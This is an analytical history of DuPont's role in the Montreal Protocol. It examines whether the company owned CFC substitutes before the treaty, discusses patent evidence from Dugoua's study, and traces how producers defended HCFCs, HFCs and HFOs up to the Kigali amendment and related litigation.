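European producers feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a rule that would let it exploit its lead. They came to accept the idea of a global limit, but only one that allowed some growth in output.

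### What the 1987 treaty required

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used to fight fires. Industrial countries had to freeze their production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels, cut them by 20 percent in 1993–94 and reach a 50 percent cut in 1998–99. The EPA and environmental groups had pushed for a complete phaseout within a decade, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition. DuPont accepted the 50 percent cut because it expected a purely American law to be worse.

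A company could make any mix of CFCs within its limit, and companies could trade their quotas. A producer could therefore keep its most profitable grades and close its weakest plants. Supply would shrink while demand was still growing, which is why the EPA expected such large windfall profits from the treaty. The limits did not cover HCFCs, which DuPont hoped to sell as replacements.

The trade provisions dealt with producers in countries that did not join. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and to list products containing the chemicals so that they could ban imports of those too. Without these bans, a factory in a non-member country could have supplied the customers that DuPont had to turn away.

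The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members. It defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so those sales would use up the allowance for its customers at home. A country that stayed outside the treaty would find it harder both to sell CFCs and to buy them. For DuPont, whose support had depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage, these terms were a large improvement on the aerosol ban.

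Ogden notes that the treaty had no penalty for reporting false figures, although every producer had a reason to exaggerate its 1986 output to get a larger quota. Even the 50 percent cut would have let chlorine keep accumulating, since the EPA thought that stopping the build-up required a cut of at least 85 percent. But the members had agreed to review the limits regularly against new evidence, which arrived almost at once.

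### March 1988

In 1987, aircraft flying through the Antarctic ozone hole detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. This firmly linked the hole to chlorine. In February 1988, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise and stop making CFCs.

DuPont refused in a letter of 4 March, which the paper *Du Pont* quotes. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, assured the senators that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." He added that there was no measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

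The United States ratified the treaty on 14 March. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists working under NASA, published a reanalysis of ozone measurements. The panel found that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969 over a band of the northern hemisphere that includes much of the United States, Europe and Japan, with winter losses of up to 6 percent in places. Computer models had predicted such losses only for the distant future. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended to the head of their division that DuPont curtail production.

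On 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. Glas later said that when he told his family, his children answered, "Dad, that's fantastic" (Abbotts, 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*).

The announcement gave no timetable. A few weeks later, a spokeswoman said DuPont expected to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century, provided it could develop non-toxic substitutes and a commercial process for making them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. That condition is important to the claim about owned substitutes, because DuPont had promised to give up CFCs only when it had something else to sell.

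Fifteen makers of foam food containers, by contrast, agreed in April to stop using the worst CFCs by the end of that year. A replacement was already on the market, and McDonald's and other chains had threatened to stop buying from them.

In March 1988 DuPont committed to future restraint, but it went on making and selling CFCs for more than seven years, so describing the company as having "stopped" can mislead. By August it had adopted 2000 as a target for the two main compounds, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

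DuPont's rivals did not rush to take its place in the CFC market. Allied-Signal and Pennwalt, two of the other four American producers, said they would leave the business too, but gave no dates. Mike Harris of ICI saw nothing new in DuPont's announcement, since the industry had known for a while that CFCs would eventually be phased out. In December 1988 Hoechst, the largest German producer, endorsed a phaseout after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. It later set a target of 1995 for ending production, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs.

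Governments acted after DuPont did. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September 1988 the head of the EPA said for the first time that countries must go beyond the treaty, and called for a complete phaseout. In March 1989 the European Community decided to end its use of the main CFCs by 2000, and a day later President Bush announced the same goal for the United States. Falkner argues that DuPont's announcement made these steps much easier, because once the largest producer had endorsed a total phaseout, politicians could no longer believe it was technically infeasible.

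### London, the Multilateral Fund and the windfall tax

In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phaseout of the five main CFCs by 2000. They also brought methyl chloroform, a solvent, under the treaty over its producers' objections. The European Community had proposed ending CFCs by 1997, but the United States and Japan held out for 2000, and DuPont doubted that it could meet the earlier date. The members also set a nonbinding target of phasing out HCFCs by 2040, or by 2020 if possible.

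Developing countries were the largest remaining gap in the treaty. Industrial countries consumed more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, so developing countries could reasonably say they hadn't caused the problem. But their use was growing fast. If large developing countries stayed outside the treaty and built their own factories, they could undo much of what its members had achieved, whatever DuPont did.

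The governments of poorer countries wanted access to the new technology and money to pay for the conversion. The industrial countries agreed to contribute to a new Multilateral Fund for this purpose. Oye and Maxwell recommend this kind of compensation for parties that would otherwise lose from a rule. The industrial countries also promised to facilitate access to the technology but rejected mandatory licensing, so DuPont and the other large producers kept control of their processes. The fund probably helped these firms too, by paying for customers in poorer countries to switch to chemicals that only a few companies could make.

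The treaty also gave developing countries more time, letting them use CFCs until 2010. *Du Pont* quotes a full-page advertisement of April 1992 in which the company promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in the "US and other developed countries." *Du Pont* accuses the industry of dumping an obsolete product on poorer countries. A more charitable reading is that those countries still had equipment that needed CFCs and no affordable way to replace it.

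In the United States, DuPont could not keep all of the profit that scarcity brought, because environmental groups persuaded Congress to put a windfall profits tax on CFCs. Besides raising revenue, such a tax makes CFCs more expensive for buyers without making them more profitable for sellers. This narrows the price gap that had kept substitutes off the market and weakens the incentive to stay in the CFC business.

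Consumption fell faster than the treaty required. By 1991 the treaty's technical advisers expected CFC use to fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of the London schedule. But DuPont gained nothing from part of this decline. The company had expected electronics firms, which used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, to wait for a drop-in substitute, but they switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 dropped from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. European aerosol makers likewise chose hydrocarbons over HCFCs.

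These losses suggest that DuPont owned only some of the substitutes for CFCs. It had good candidates for cooling equipment, but in other uses customers found replacements that DuPont didn't sell.

### Resistance to a faster timetable

DuPont supported CFC regulation in principle from 1986 but fought over its pace for several years. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation." In January 1990, nearly two years after announcing its own phaseout, it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry predictions about the cost of regulation. DuPont also opposed early limits on HCFCs.

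In October 1991 DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994, three to five years sooner than it had planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). DuPont had described this deadline as severely disruptive less than two years earlier. It cited new international findings that ozone was disappearing faster than scientists had expected. But its replacements were also much closer to large-scale sale by then, and its executives were now urging the head of the EPA to speed up the official timetable.

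In 1992 President Bush set a new American deadline of the end of 1995 for phasing out CFCs. That November, the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Copenhagen and agreed to eliminate most CFCs by 1996. This time the date caused little controversy.

By 1993 DuPont planned to stop producing CFCs in 1994, earlier than its customers were ready for. American car makers were only due to introduce air conditioners that used the new coolant that same year, and they pointed out that 140 million cars already on the road would still need CFCs for servicing. The government, worried about angry drivers, asked DuPont to keep producing for another year. Environmentalists criticized the request, and it embarrassed both the government and DuPont, but the car makers got the extra year of production.

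The American phaseout survived one late challenge in 1995, when two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills to delay or cancel it. A House subcommittee also held a hearing on the science behind the phaseout (AIP, *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout*, 1995). Neither bill became law. By then the big producers had built plants for the replacements, so a reprieve for cheap CFCs would have hurt them. This made their restraint commercially stable, unlike DuPont's in 1988, when the company had made a promise but had not yet built the plants.

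### Why DuPont did it

Patent expiry is the easiest explanation to rule out. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry had backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the phaseout made room for more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them. Their denial is weak evidence on its own, but the dates support it. The Freon patent ran out in the 1950s, according to Voice Media Group's *Freon Easy*, a newspaper feature. If that is right, the expiry helps explain why CFCs were a low-margin commodity, but it can't explain why DuPont changed course thirty years later.

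DuPont's managers attributed the decision to science. Dwight Bedsole, one of them, told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effect on the business during the week it was made. Haas (1992), writing from outside the company, draws on more than 35 interviews to reach a related conclusion in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. He argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded DuPont and the American government, which changed the choices that other firms and governments faced.

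The best evidence for this view is the timing. The price of CFCs and the prospects of the substitutes can hardly have changed between 4 March and 24 March 1988. But between those dates the Ozone Trends Panel, which included one of DuPont's own scientists, reported a new finding that ozone had already declined well outside Antarctica.

Falkner is not convinced that the science alone explains DuPont's decision, because the panel's report was not conclusive about the cause of the ozone loss and did not call for any particular policy. DuPont could have gone on defending the treaty's 50 percent cut as a sensible precaution, as most users of CFCs did. The timing also supports Falkner's doubt. The strongest evidence that chlorine was to blame, from the Antarctic flights, was already months old when Heckert wrote to the senators. If DuPont had simply been following the science, it should have acted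 in the autumn.

Bedsole's testimony may well be accurate and still show very little. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's managers had understood the commercial side since 1986, when they decided that the future lay in substitutes. They didn't need to discuss it again in March 1988. That week they had to decide whether to go faster and whether to say so publicly.

Fear of stricter American rules is hard to separate from the influence of science, because bad news about ozone also made tougher laws more likely. DuPont's officials expected the panel's findings to speed up regulation. The threat of stricter rules was also real in 1986 and 1987. At a hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee asked the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, whether Chafee's ozone bills had helped in the talks, and Benedick agreed that they had. Fear of American rules explains DuPont's preference for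 a treaty well, because a firm that expects to be regulated anyway will want rules that also bind competitors such as ICI and Atochem.

It does less to explain why DuPont announced a phaseout alone, when the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. Falkner's emphasis on political leadership helps explain that decision. By going first, DuPont could hope to work with governments on an "orderly" phaseout, with dates that suited its investments. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's vice-president for external affairs made a similar argument to his colleagues. He warned that if DuPont didn't announce its withdrawal, a competitor would, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. But the announcement alarmed customers who had been DuPont's political allies for a decade and now wondered who would service their equipment.

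Profit explains more of the pattern than any of these. It fits DuPont's insistence on a global rule, its preference for a slow start, its defence of HCFCs and its sudden support for a faster phase-out once the replacements were nearly ready. DuPont's managers also spoke openly about profit. In 1988 the head of the Freon division said, "There is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there," as quoted by Dialogue Earth.

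Still, the profit that DuPont expected was uncertain. In 1988 the company thought that its main substitutes were at least five years away, and a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. The market later turned out smaller than DuPont had planned for, and the tax took part of the gains. Falkner even says that the industry never found a win-win solution and that it lost a profitable niche. Maxwell and Briscoe are more positive about the outcome, but they give no figure for what DuPont eventually earned and have much better evidence of what it hoped for.

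Profit also cannot explain why DuPont was the producer that moved. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves write that the European producers had the same long-term economic interests, and ICI was a serious competitor in the race for substitutes. But ICI did not face the EPA at home, and it had not lost its aerosol customers in the 1970s. The most plausible explanation is that DuPont wanted a global rule because of the threat of American regulation, could accept one because it expected to profit, and made its announcement in March 1988, instead of a year or two later, because of the Ozone Trends Panel.

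DuPont's conduct at the start of the decade supports this reading. DuPont had already made its public promise, and its chemists had identified several possible replacements. When the threat of regulation faded, the company stopped funding work on them and kept selling CFCs.

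## Did DuPont have a substitute before the treaty?

When DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, it already knew the most likely replacement for the most common refrigerant. Many accounts of the ozone treaty conclude from this that the substitute came before the restraint. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., quoted in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after the treaty's signing. Pielke was answering Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Parson argues that all the advances that made the alternatives viable came after governments agreed to halve CFC production.

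Pielke and Parson disagree less about the facts than about what counts as having a substitute. A firm may know of a molecule that should work, or hold a patent on a way to make it. It may have a product that tests have shown is safe to breathe and works in customers' machines. Or it may have a working plant that makes the product at a price customers will pay. Only a firm with such a plant can earn money from the substitute, so only that firm owns it in the full sense.

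### HFC-134a from 1980 to 1990

Identifying possible substitutes was the easy part of replacing CFCs. CFC-12, the common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. The hydrogen makes the molecule less stable, so most of it breaks down before it can reach the ozone layer. Parson says any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen such candidates as soon as CFCs came under suspicion in 1974. Within a few years, laboratories at DuPont, ICI, Allied and Atochem had confirmed that there were possible ways to make them.

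DuPont spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. A 1979 DuPont report, as paraphrased by Parson and quoted in Grist, concluded that the alternatives were possible in principle but all had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and needed ten more years of research. So in 1980 DuPont had a process patent showing that its chemists could make HFC-134a, but not that they could make it cheaply or that it was safe. The patent was also losing value, because American patents then ran for 17 years from grant, and one granted at the start of the 1980s would expire within a few years of the end of CFC production.

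At an EPA workshop in the summer of 1986, Parson says, DuPont repeated its 1979 message about substitutes because it had done no research in between. Audiences in 1979 had taken the message to mean that substitutes were a remote prospect, but in 1986, after skilful spinning by environmental advocates and EPA officials, most people took it to mean that several years of work and a higher price would probably produce some. DuPont's September 1986 statement in favour of a treaty fits Parson's account. In it, Glas wrote that the company had "recently reviewed and updated our earlier work," which sounds more like rereading old files than running new experiments. DuPont did restart its research that year, before the treaty.

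Safety was the main unknown. Toxicity testing has three tiers, according to *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The first two cover the immediate effects of exposure and the effects of repeated exposure, and together take about a year. The third looks for cancer and other effects of lifetime exposure, and takes several years. In January 1987 DuPont told Congress that three candidates had already failed, and in May it reported early bad signs for a fourth. A committee of experts that the EPA convened that spring ranked HFC-134a as the leading replacement for CFC-12, but only the first tier of tests on it was complete. The committee worried that later tests might force producers to abandon even the best candidates.

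In March 1988 DuPont estimated that key substitutes were at least five years away, which was no more optimistic than its estimate eighteen months earlier. "There aren't any guarantees," Steed told the Los Angeles Times about HFC-134a. In January 1988 more than a dozen American, European and Japanese companies had agreed to pay jointly for toxicity tests on HFC-134a and one other compound, and expected the work to take five to seven years. A firm that secretly had a finished product would have had little reason to share its testing with competitors.

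After that, DuPont moved quickly. It committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In September 1988 it announced plans to produce HFC-134a commercially, years before the long-term tests could finish. The trade press did not expect anyone to produce it commercially before 1993, but Falkner reports that in 1989 DuPont promised to start by the end of 1990. It sold its first HFC refrigerants under the brand name Suva in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. The main producers together made only about 200 tonnes of HFC-134a in 1990, compared with 73,800 in 1995.

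| | Known molecule | Patent | Tested product | Working plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Yes | One manufacturing process | No | No |
| 1986 | Yes | Little change | No | No |
| 1988 | Yes | More applications | Short-term tests done, long-term tests starting | Announced |
| 1990 | Yes | About 20 HFC refrigerant applications by the end of 1989 | Long-term tests under way | Due by the end of the year |

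By this measure, DuPont did not own a substitute for CFC-12 when it endorsed a treaty in 1986, when governments signed the treaty in 1987, or when it promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

Two facts support the usual story. First, American prices roughly doubled between the late 1970s and 1988, so DuPont's early programme was about as large per year in real terms as its spending in 1988, and DuPont learned a good deal from it. Second, DuPont beat its own five-year estimate by about two years, and it had a motive to exaggerate the difficulty in 1988 because it wanted a slow timetable. But most of the five years were for toxicity testing, and DuPont began production before the tests ended. ICI was just as quick. According to *Meeting the Challenge* (Lee-Mortimer, 1994), it began its programme in 1987 and opened a plant for the same refrigerant at Runcorn in England by the end of 1990. Any secret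 lead DuPont had in 1986 was therefore worth very little four years later.

### Counting patents and articles

The most systematic evidence comes from *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), in which the economist Eugenie Dugoua tests whether the treaty caused the research or merely followed it. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the study in June 2023 and published it in 2025. A working paper from June 2023 gives the method and results in detail.

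Dugoua began with a list of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry study of December 1988 and two from histories of the treaty. She searched the text of scientific articles and American patents for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names) and found 1,926 articles and 3,270 patents. She dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the time of invention than the grant date.

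Before 1987 there were few patents on these molecules, and the number was not rising, but afterwards it climbed steeply. Patents on HFC-134a went from an average of one a year to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Chemical research in general might have boomed at the same time, so the rise alone does not prove that the treaty caused it. For comparison, Dugoua used chemicals that had similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. She took them from the American list of hazardous air pollutants, which includes benzene and formaldehyde.

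Dugoua made the comparison in two ways. The simpler method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the increase for the comparison chemicals from the increase for the substitutes. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown similarly. To make that plausible, she used the 28 pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. She also adjusted for differences in subject matter, which she estimated from the words in each document.

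This method has the weakness of counting nearly two-fifths of the patents more than once, because they mention more than one of the 14 molecules. Dugoua's other method, synthetic control, treats the 14 as a single chemical and counts each patent once. It compares that chemical with a blend of pollutants, weighted to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between them after 1987.

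| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–92 | Extra articles a year, 1988–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per molecule (almost 400% more) | 13 per molecule (over 500% more) |
| Synthetic control | 84 in total (about 135% more) | 49 in total (about 177% more) |

Twenty-one patents a year for each of 14 molecules makes 294, more than three times the 84 from the synthetic control. The lower figure is safer to quote because it avoids double counting, and even that means patenting more than doubled. To check that chance had not produced the gap, Dugoua repeated the exercise for each pollutant as if the treaty had applied to it, and most showed a much smaller change. The effect on patents becomes statistically significant in 1989 in both methods.

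The estimates capture more than the effect of the treaty, though. They include anything that affected these chemicals but not the pollutants after 1987, including the tougher limits of 1990 and 1992 and the American law that put them into effect. Bad news about ozone may also have contributed. Dugoua tested one way this could have happened, through public alarm, by looking at six substitutes with no consumer uses, where alarm should have mattered less. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply. She did not separate the effect of the treaty's signing in 1987 from that of DuPont's announcement six months later, which made it clear to every customer and competitor that CFCs were finished.

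Much of the new work concerned how to use the substitute molecules, some of which chemists had known since the 1930s. For example, the oil in a refrigerator's compressor circulates with the coolant, and the mineral oils that worked with CFC-12 do not mix well with HFC-134a. Lubricant patents that mentioned the substitutes were rare or absent before 1987 and common afterwards.

### The suspicion of a secret breakthrough

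Patents cannot settle the question if firms hid inventions they had made earlier. DuPont's European rivals suspected this in 1986. Dugoua cites a similar view from Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives." Dugoua also lists a 2016 work by Geoffrey Heal among the accounts in which substitutes were already available or a breakthrough led the industry to accept cuts.

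Grist quotes Parson tracing the breakthrough story to a 1993 article based on interviews with ICI executives, who said that DuPont had made a secret discovery and that the American government had pushed the treaty through to help it. The description fits an article by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner on the British response to ozone depletion. If that is the one, Maxwell later became more cautious, since Maxwell and Briscoe credit DuPont with only "limited" progress by 1986. ICI's executives were also poor witnesses, because they had no access to DuPont's laboratories and a secret discovery was a convenient explanation for why a competitor had suddenly started asking for regulation.

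Dugoua's test for hidden inventions relies on the incentives the treaty created. Before 1987, a firm with a good process for making a substitute might not have bothered to patent it, since there was no market. Once governments had signed, the process was valuable. Several competitors were working on the same few molecules, and whoever filed first could shut the others out. A firm with finished but unpatented inventions should therefore have filed them within weeks or months, and the number of patent filings should have peaked suddenly and then dropped.

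The monthly counts show no such peak. Applications rose gradually over the next two years, as one would expect if firms were starting research and applying for patents as results came in. Firms that had patented substitutes before 1987 followed much the same path as firms that had not, although a gap gradually opened between them. Newcomers made up 87 percent of the firms with patents after 1987 and accounted for 43 percent of the patents.

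DuPont and Allied were the quickest to apply for patents and applied for the most. Their applications also rose gradually, and most date from after 1989. But in the weeks after the treaty was signed, both companies applied for a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily. Dugoua takes this as a sign that they had a head start in some technologies. These early patents are the best evidence for Pielke's side. The total of more than 20 patents is weaker evidence because it combines applications from before and after the signing, and the dispute is about whether the substitute came before the treaty.

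The test is better at detecting a stockpile of inventions across the industry than one good idea at one company. A single valuable process would add one or two applications to the monthly count, too few to notice in a graph. A firm that felt sure of its lead might also delay filing, since a later patent expires later. Much of what DuPont needed to know would never appear in a patent, such as a pilot plant's yield, toxicity test results or an estimate of what customers would pay.

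Patent counts can miss a large research programme. DuPont spent $70 million on research in the late 1970s, largely within the years that Dugoua's patent data cover, yet the patent count stays flat. A low count in 1986 therefore cannot prove that DuPont knew little or expected little.

DuPont's share price is not useful evidence either, because CFCs were too small a part of the company's revenue to move it. The remaining evidence is people's recollections. The German refrigeration magazine Die Kälte reports that DuPont at times discussed leaving the business entirely, since the replacements required huge investments in a very short time. It quotes a man named Vogelsberg as saying that this would have meant giving up a $750 million business. The article adds that leaving would have made commercial sense but that ethical concerns mattered more. This account flatters DuPont, but managers who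 were certain of a profitable substitute would not have needed to discuss leaving.

### Expecting to win the race

In Dugoua's reading, governments and firms agreed to the ozone treaty because they *expected* the costs to be low, and the research that the treaty set off then made them low. This also explains why negotiators could not get a complete ban in 1987 but agreed on one three years later. Economists have often treated the treaty instead as proof that countries cooperate only when it costs them little, and have inferred that substitutes must already have existed. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, is closer to Dugoua and writes that many people believed that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation." In 1986, DuPont could offer only a promise of substitutes.

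Expecting to find a substitute can be enough to make a firm support a rule. The invented firm described earlier earns 100 from a dangerous product and would earn 130 from a substitute once a rule stopped its rivals. Suppose it does not have the substitute yet and would earn nothing if the research failed. Ignoring research costs, it expects to gain from the rule only if it thinks the research has more than a 77 percent chance of success. But if it expects national regulation to cut its earnings from the dangerous product to 50 anyway, a 40 percent chance is enough. A firm that expects such regulation can reasonably ask for a global rule while its best candidate is still untested.

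In 1986, every large CFC producer knew which molecules could serve as substitutes, but DuPont had a better chance of winning the market for them. It had a big research budget, a record of developing difficult chemicals and some experience left over from the 1970s. It had the same strengths in 1981, but it applied them to substitutes only when it expected regulation.

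## HCFCs, HFCs and HFOs: how the owners defended the replacements

DuPont and its competitors spent heavily on replacements for CFCs, and the replacements turned out to be harmful too. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, and HFCs warm the climate. Some HFOs, the newest family, leave a persistent acid in the world's water. Each time, the owners had recently paid to develop the product at risk.

In the invented example, a rule against the dangerous product is worth 30 to the firm with a substitute. A second rule, against the substitute, would cost the firm all 130 that the substitute earns, unless the firm had a third product ready. The firm should therefore fight the second rule much harder than it pushed for the first. It should also worry about cheap alternatives that nobody owns, because they can take its customers even without a rule.

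### HCFCs

Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, might soon be unacceptable. Falkner recounts that producers expanded their output of it anyway. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. In January 1990, when environmental groups wanted Congress to ban many HCFCs, DuPont testified that legislators should "be sceptical about claims that technologies other than HCFCs are viable" for every use in the near term.

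According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in the substitutes, and that without HCFCs many users would keep using CFCs for longer, so more chlorine would reach the atmosphere.

The second argument is better than it sounds. HCFC-123 does less than 2 percent as much damage to ozone as CFC-12, so if it replaced CFCs in 40 percent of their old uses, the yearly damage would be under 0.8 percent of what CFCs had done. One extra year of CFCs in those same uses would do as much harm as 50 years of HCFC-123. HCFC-22 is worse, at roughly 5 percent of the damage of CFC-12, and HCFCs do their damage sooner because they break down faster. But DuPont's arithmetic applies only to customers who would otherwise have kept using CFCs. Selling an HCFC to a customer who could have switched to something without chlorine increased the damage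 to ozone.

Congress was not persuaded, and in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 it limited HCFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most harmful HCFCs, but it still defended less harmful ones such as HCFC-123.

Not all producers sided with DuPont. DuPont, France's Elf Atochem (formerly Atochem) and Italy's Montedison were expanding HCFCs while they developed HFCs. ICI added no HCFC capacity and invested in HFCs, then told its customers and the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. Most European governments campaigned for an early end to some HCFCs while the United States held back, a reversal of the early 1980s, when the United States had wanted strict limits on CFCs and Europe had resisted.

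France was the exception in Europe, and it was also the home of Elf Atochem. A general European enthusiasm for the environment doesn't easily explain the split, because Britain and France had both defended CFCs a few years earlier and now differed in the same way as their chemical companies. Falkner's account doesn't rule out other influences on the two governments, but their companies' investments predict their positions better than the governments' earlier records do.

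The owners of HCFCs won long phase-out periods. At the Copenhagen meeting of 1992, the American delegation, with French support, secured permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. In 1993 the European Commission proposed ending HCFC use in the European Community by 2014 while letting European producers continue to export. In 1995 the treaty's technical panel found that a 2015 deadline was feasible but would cost too much, because existing equipment would last well beyond that date. Governments agreed on 2020, with supplies for servicing old equipment allowed for another ten years.

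The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the HCFC schedule again in 2007, mainly to protect the climate, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). By 2017 the world had ended 99 percent of its production of controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and Andersen and colleagues expected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to pre-1980 levels around mid-century. Defending HCFCs delayed the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals but did not prevent it.

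### Customers who bypassed the chemical companies

In 1987, electronics firms seemed to have little choice but to keep buying CFC-113, which they used as a cleaning solvent. Chemical companies warned that it would be harder to replace than the main coolants, and the American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications.

In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived cleaner could replace CFC-113. Other companies switched to water-based cleaning or to methods that required no cleaning, and by 1991 some plants had cut their CFC use by 95 percent. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by 54 percent between 1988 and 1992, while the chemical industry was still looking for a replacement to sell.

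Falkner gives three reasons for this speed. The solvent was a tiny part of a finished product's cost and did not remain in the product. Electronics firms had no close ties to the chemical companies and were used to changing their processes often. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace."

Refrigerator makers, by contrast, worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new coolant. Use of ozone-depleting chemicals in cooling kept rising, from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Many firms had to change coolants twice, first to HCFC-22 and then, by the mid-1990s, to HFC-134a.

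Hydrocarbons such as propane and isobutane also work as coolants. They don't harm ozone and do very little harm to the climate, and nobody holds a patent on them, but they burn easily. Manufacturers knew about the technology and had rejected it. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German company, to build ten hydrocarbon refrigerators as a trial. Greenpeace promoted the design, called Greenfreeze, while the large German manufacturers campaigned against it. The campaign damaged the manufacturers' reputations, customers liked the new refrigerators, and the manufacturers soon adopted the technology. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. Hoechst, which had been expanding HFC production to replace its CFC business, lost most of that market to hydrocarbons.

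Greenfreeze failed to enter the American market. Health and safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out, and buyers believed that the European models used more electricity. American manufacturers had also just redesigned their products around HFC-134a, with HCFCs in the insulating foam, and advertised them as "CFC-free." These manufacturers were DuPont's customers, and they now defended its substitute because they had no reason to pay for another redesign. In Falkner's account, they blocked the hydrocarbon technology from going further.

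American rules on hydrocarbon refrigerants loosened slowly. As late as 2018 the EPA issued a rule making it easier to use propane and isobutane in household refrigerators, according to The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA*. Avipsa Mahapatra of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told the outlet that people in other countries laughed at the idea of campaigning for hydrocarbon refrigerators because they had used such refrigerators since the 1990s.

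Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to other fluorinated chemicals, which were the owners' products. The rest changed to different technologies, leaked less or disappeared. But the estimate counts uses, not sales, and large commercial cooling systems, the biggest part of the refrigeration market, stayed with HCFCs and HFCs.

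### Honeywell and Chemours ask for HFC limits

HFC emissions grew with the number of air conditioners. R-404A, an HFC blend common in supermarkets, traps 3,922 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, 197 countries meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, although they do not deplete ozone. Full compliance would avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century.

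By then two American companies, Honeywell and Chemours, also made and sold HFOs. Chemours had taken over DuPont's refrigerants when DuPont spun it off in 2015. The best known HFO is HFO-1234yf, a coolant for car air conditioners that traps only four times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Both companies wanted governments to limit HFCs, and they soon had to defend such limits in court.

Under the Clean Air Act, a company may not replace an ozone-depleting chemical with a harmful substitute if a safer one is available. The EPA keeps lists of acceptable and prohibited substitutes, and in 1994 it accepted HFCs for many uses. In 2015 it withdrew its acceptance of 38 HFCs and HFC blends in 25 uses because of their effect on the climate. Two HFC makers, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued. Honeywell, Chemours and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, joined the case on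 the EPA's side.

The case depended on the meaning of "replace." The EPA argued that a manufacturer replaces the old ozone-depleting chemical every time it fills another product with the substitute. In August 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court ruled that a manufacturer that had switched to HFCs had already replaced the old chemical, so the EPA could not use this law to make it switch again. The agency could still prohibit HFCs as a substitute for companies that had not yet given up ozone-depleting chemicals.

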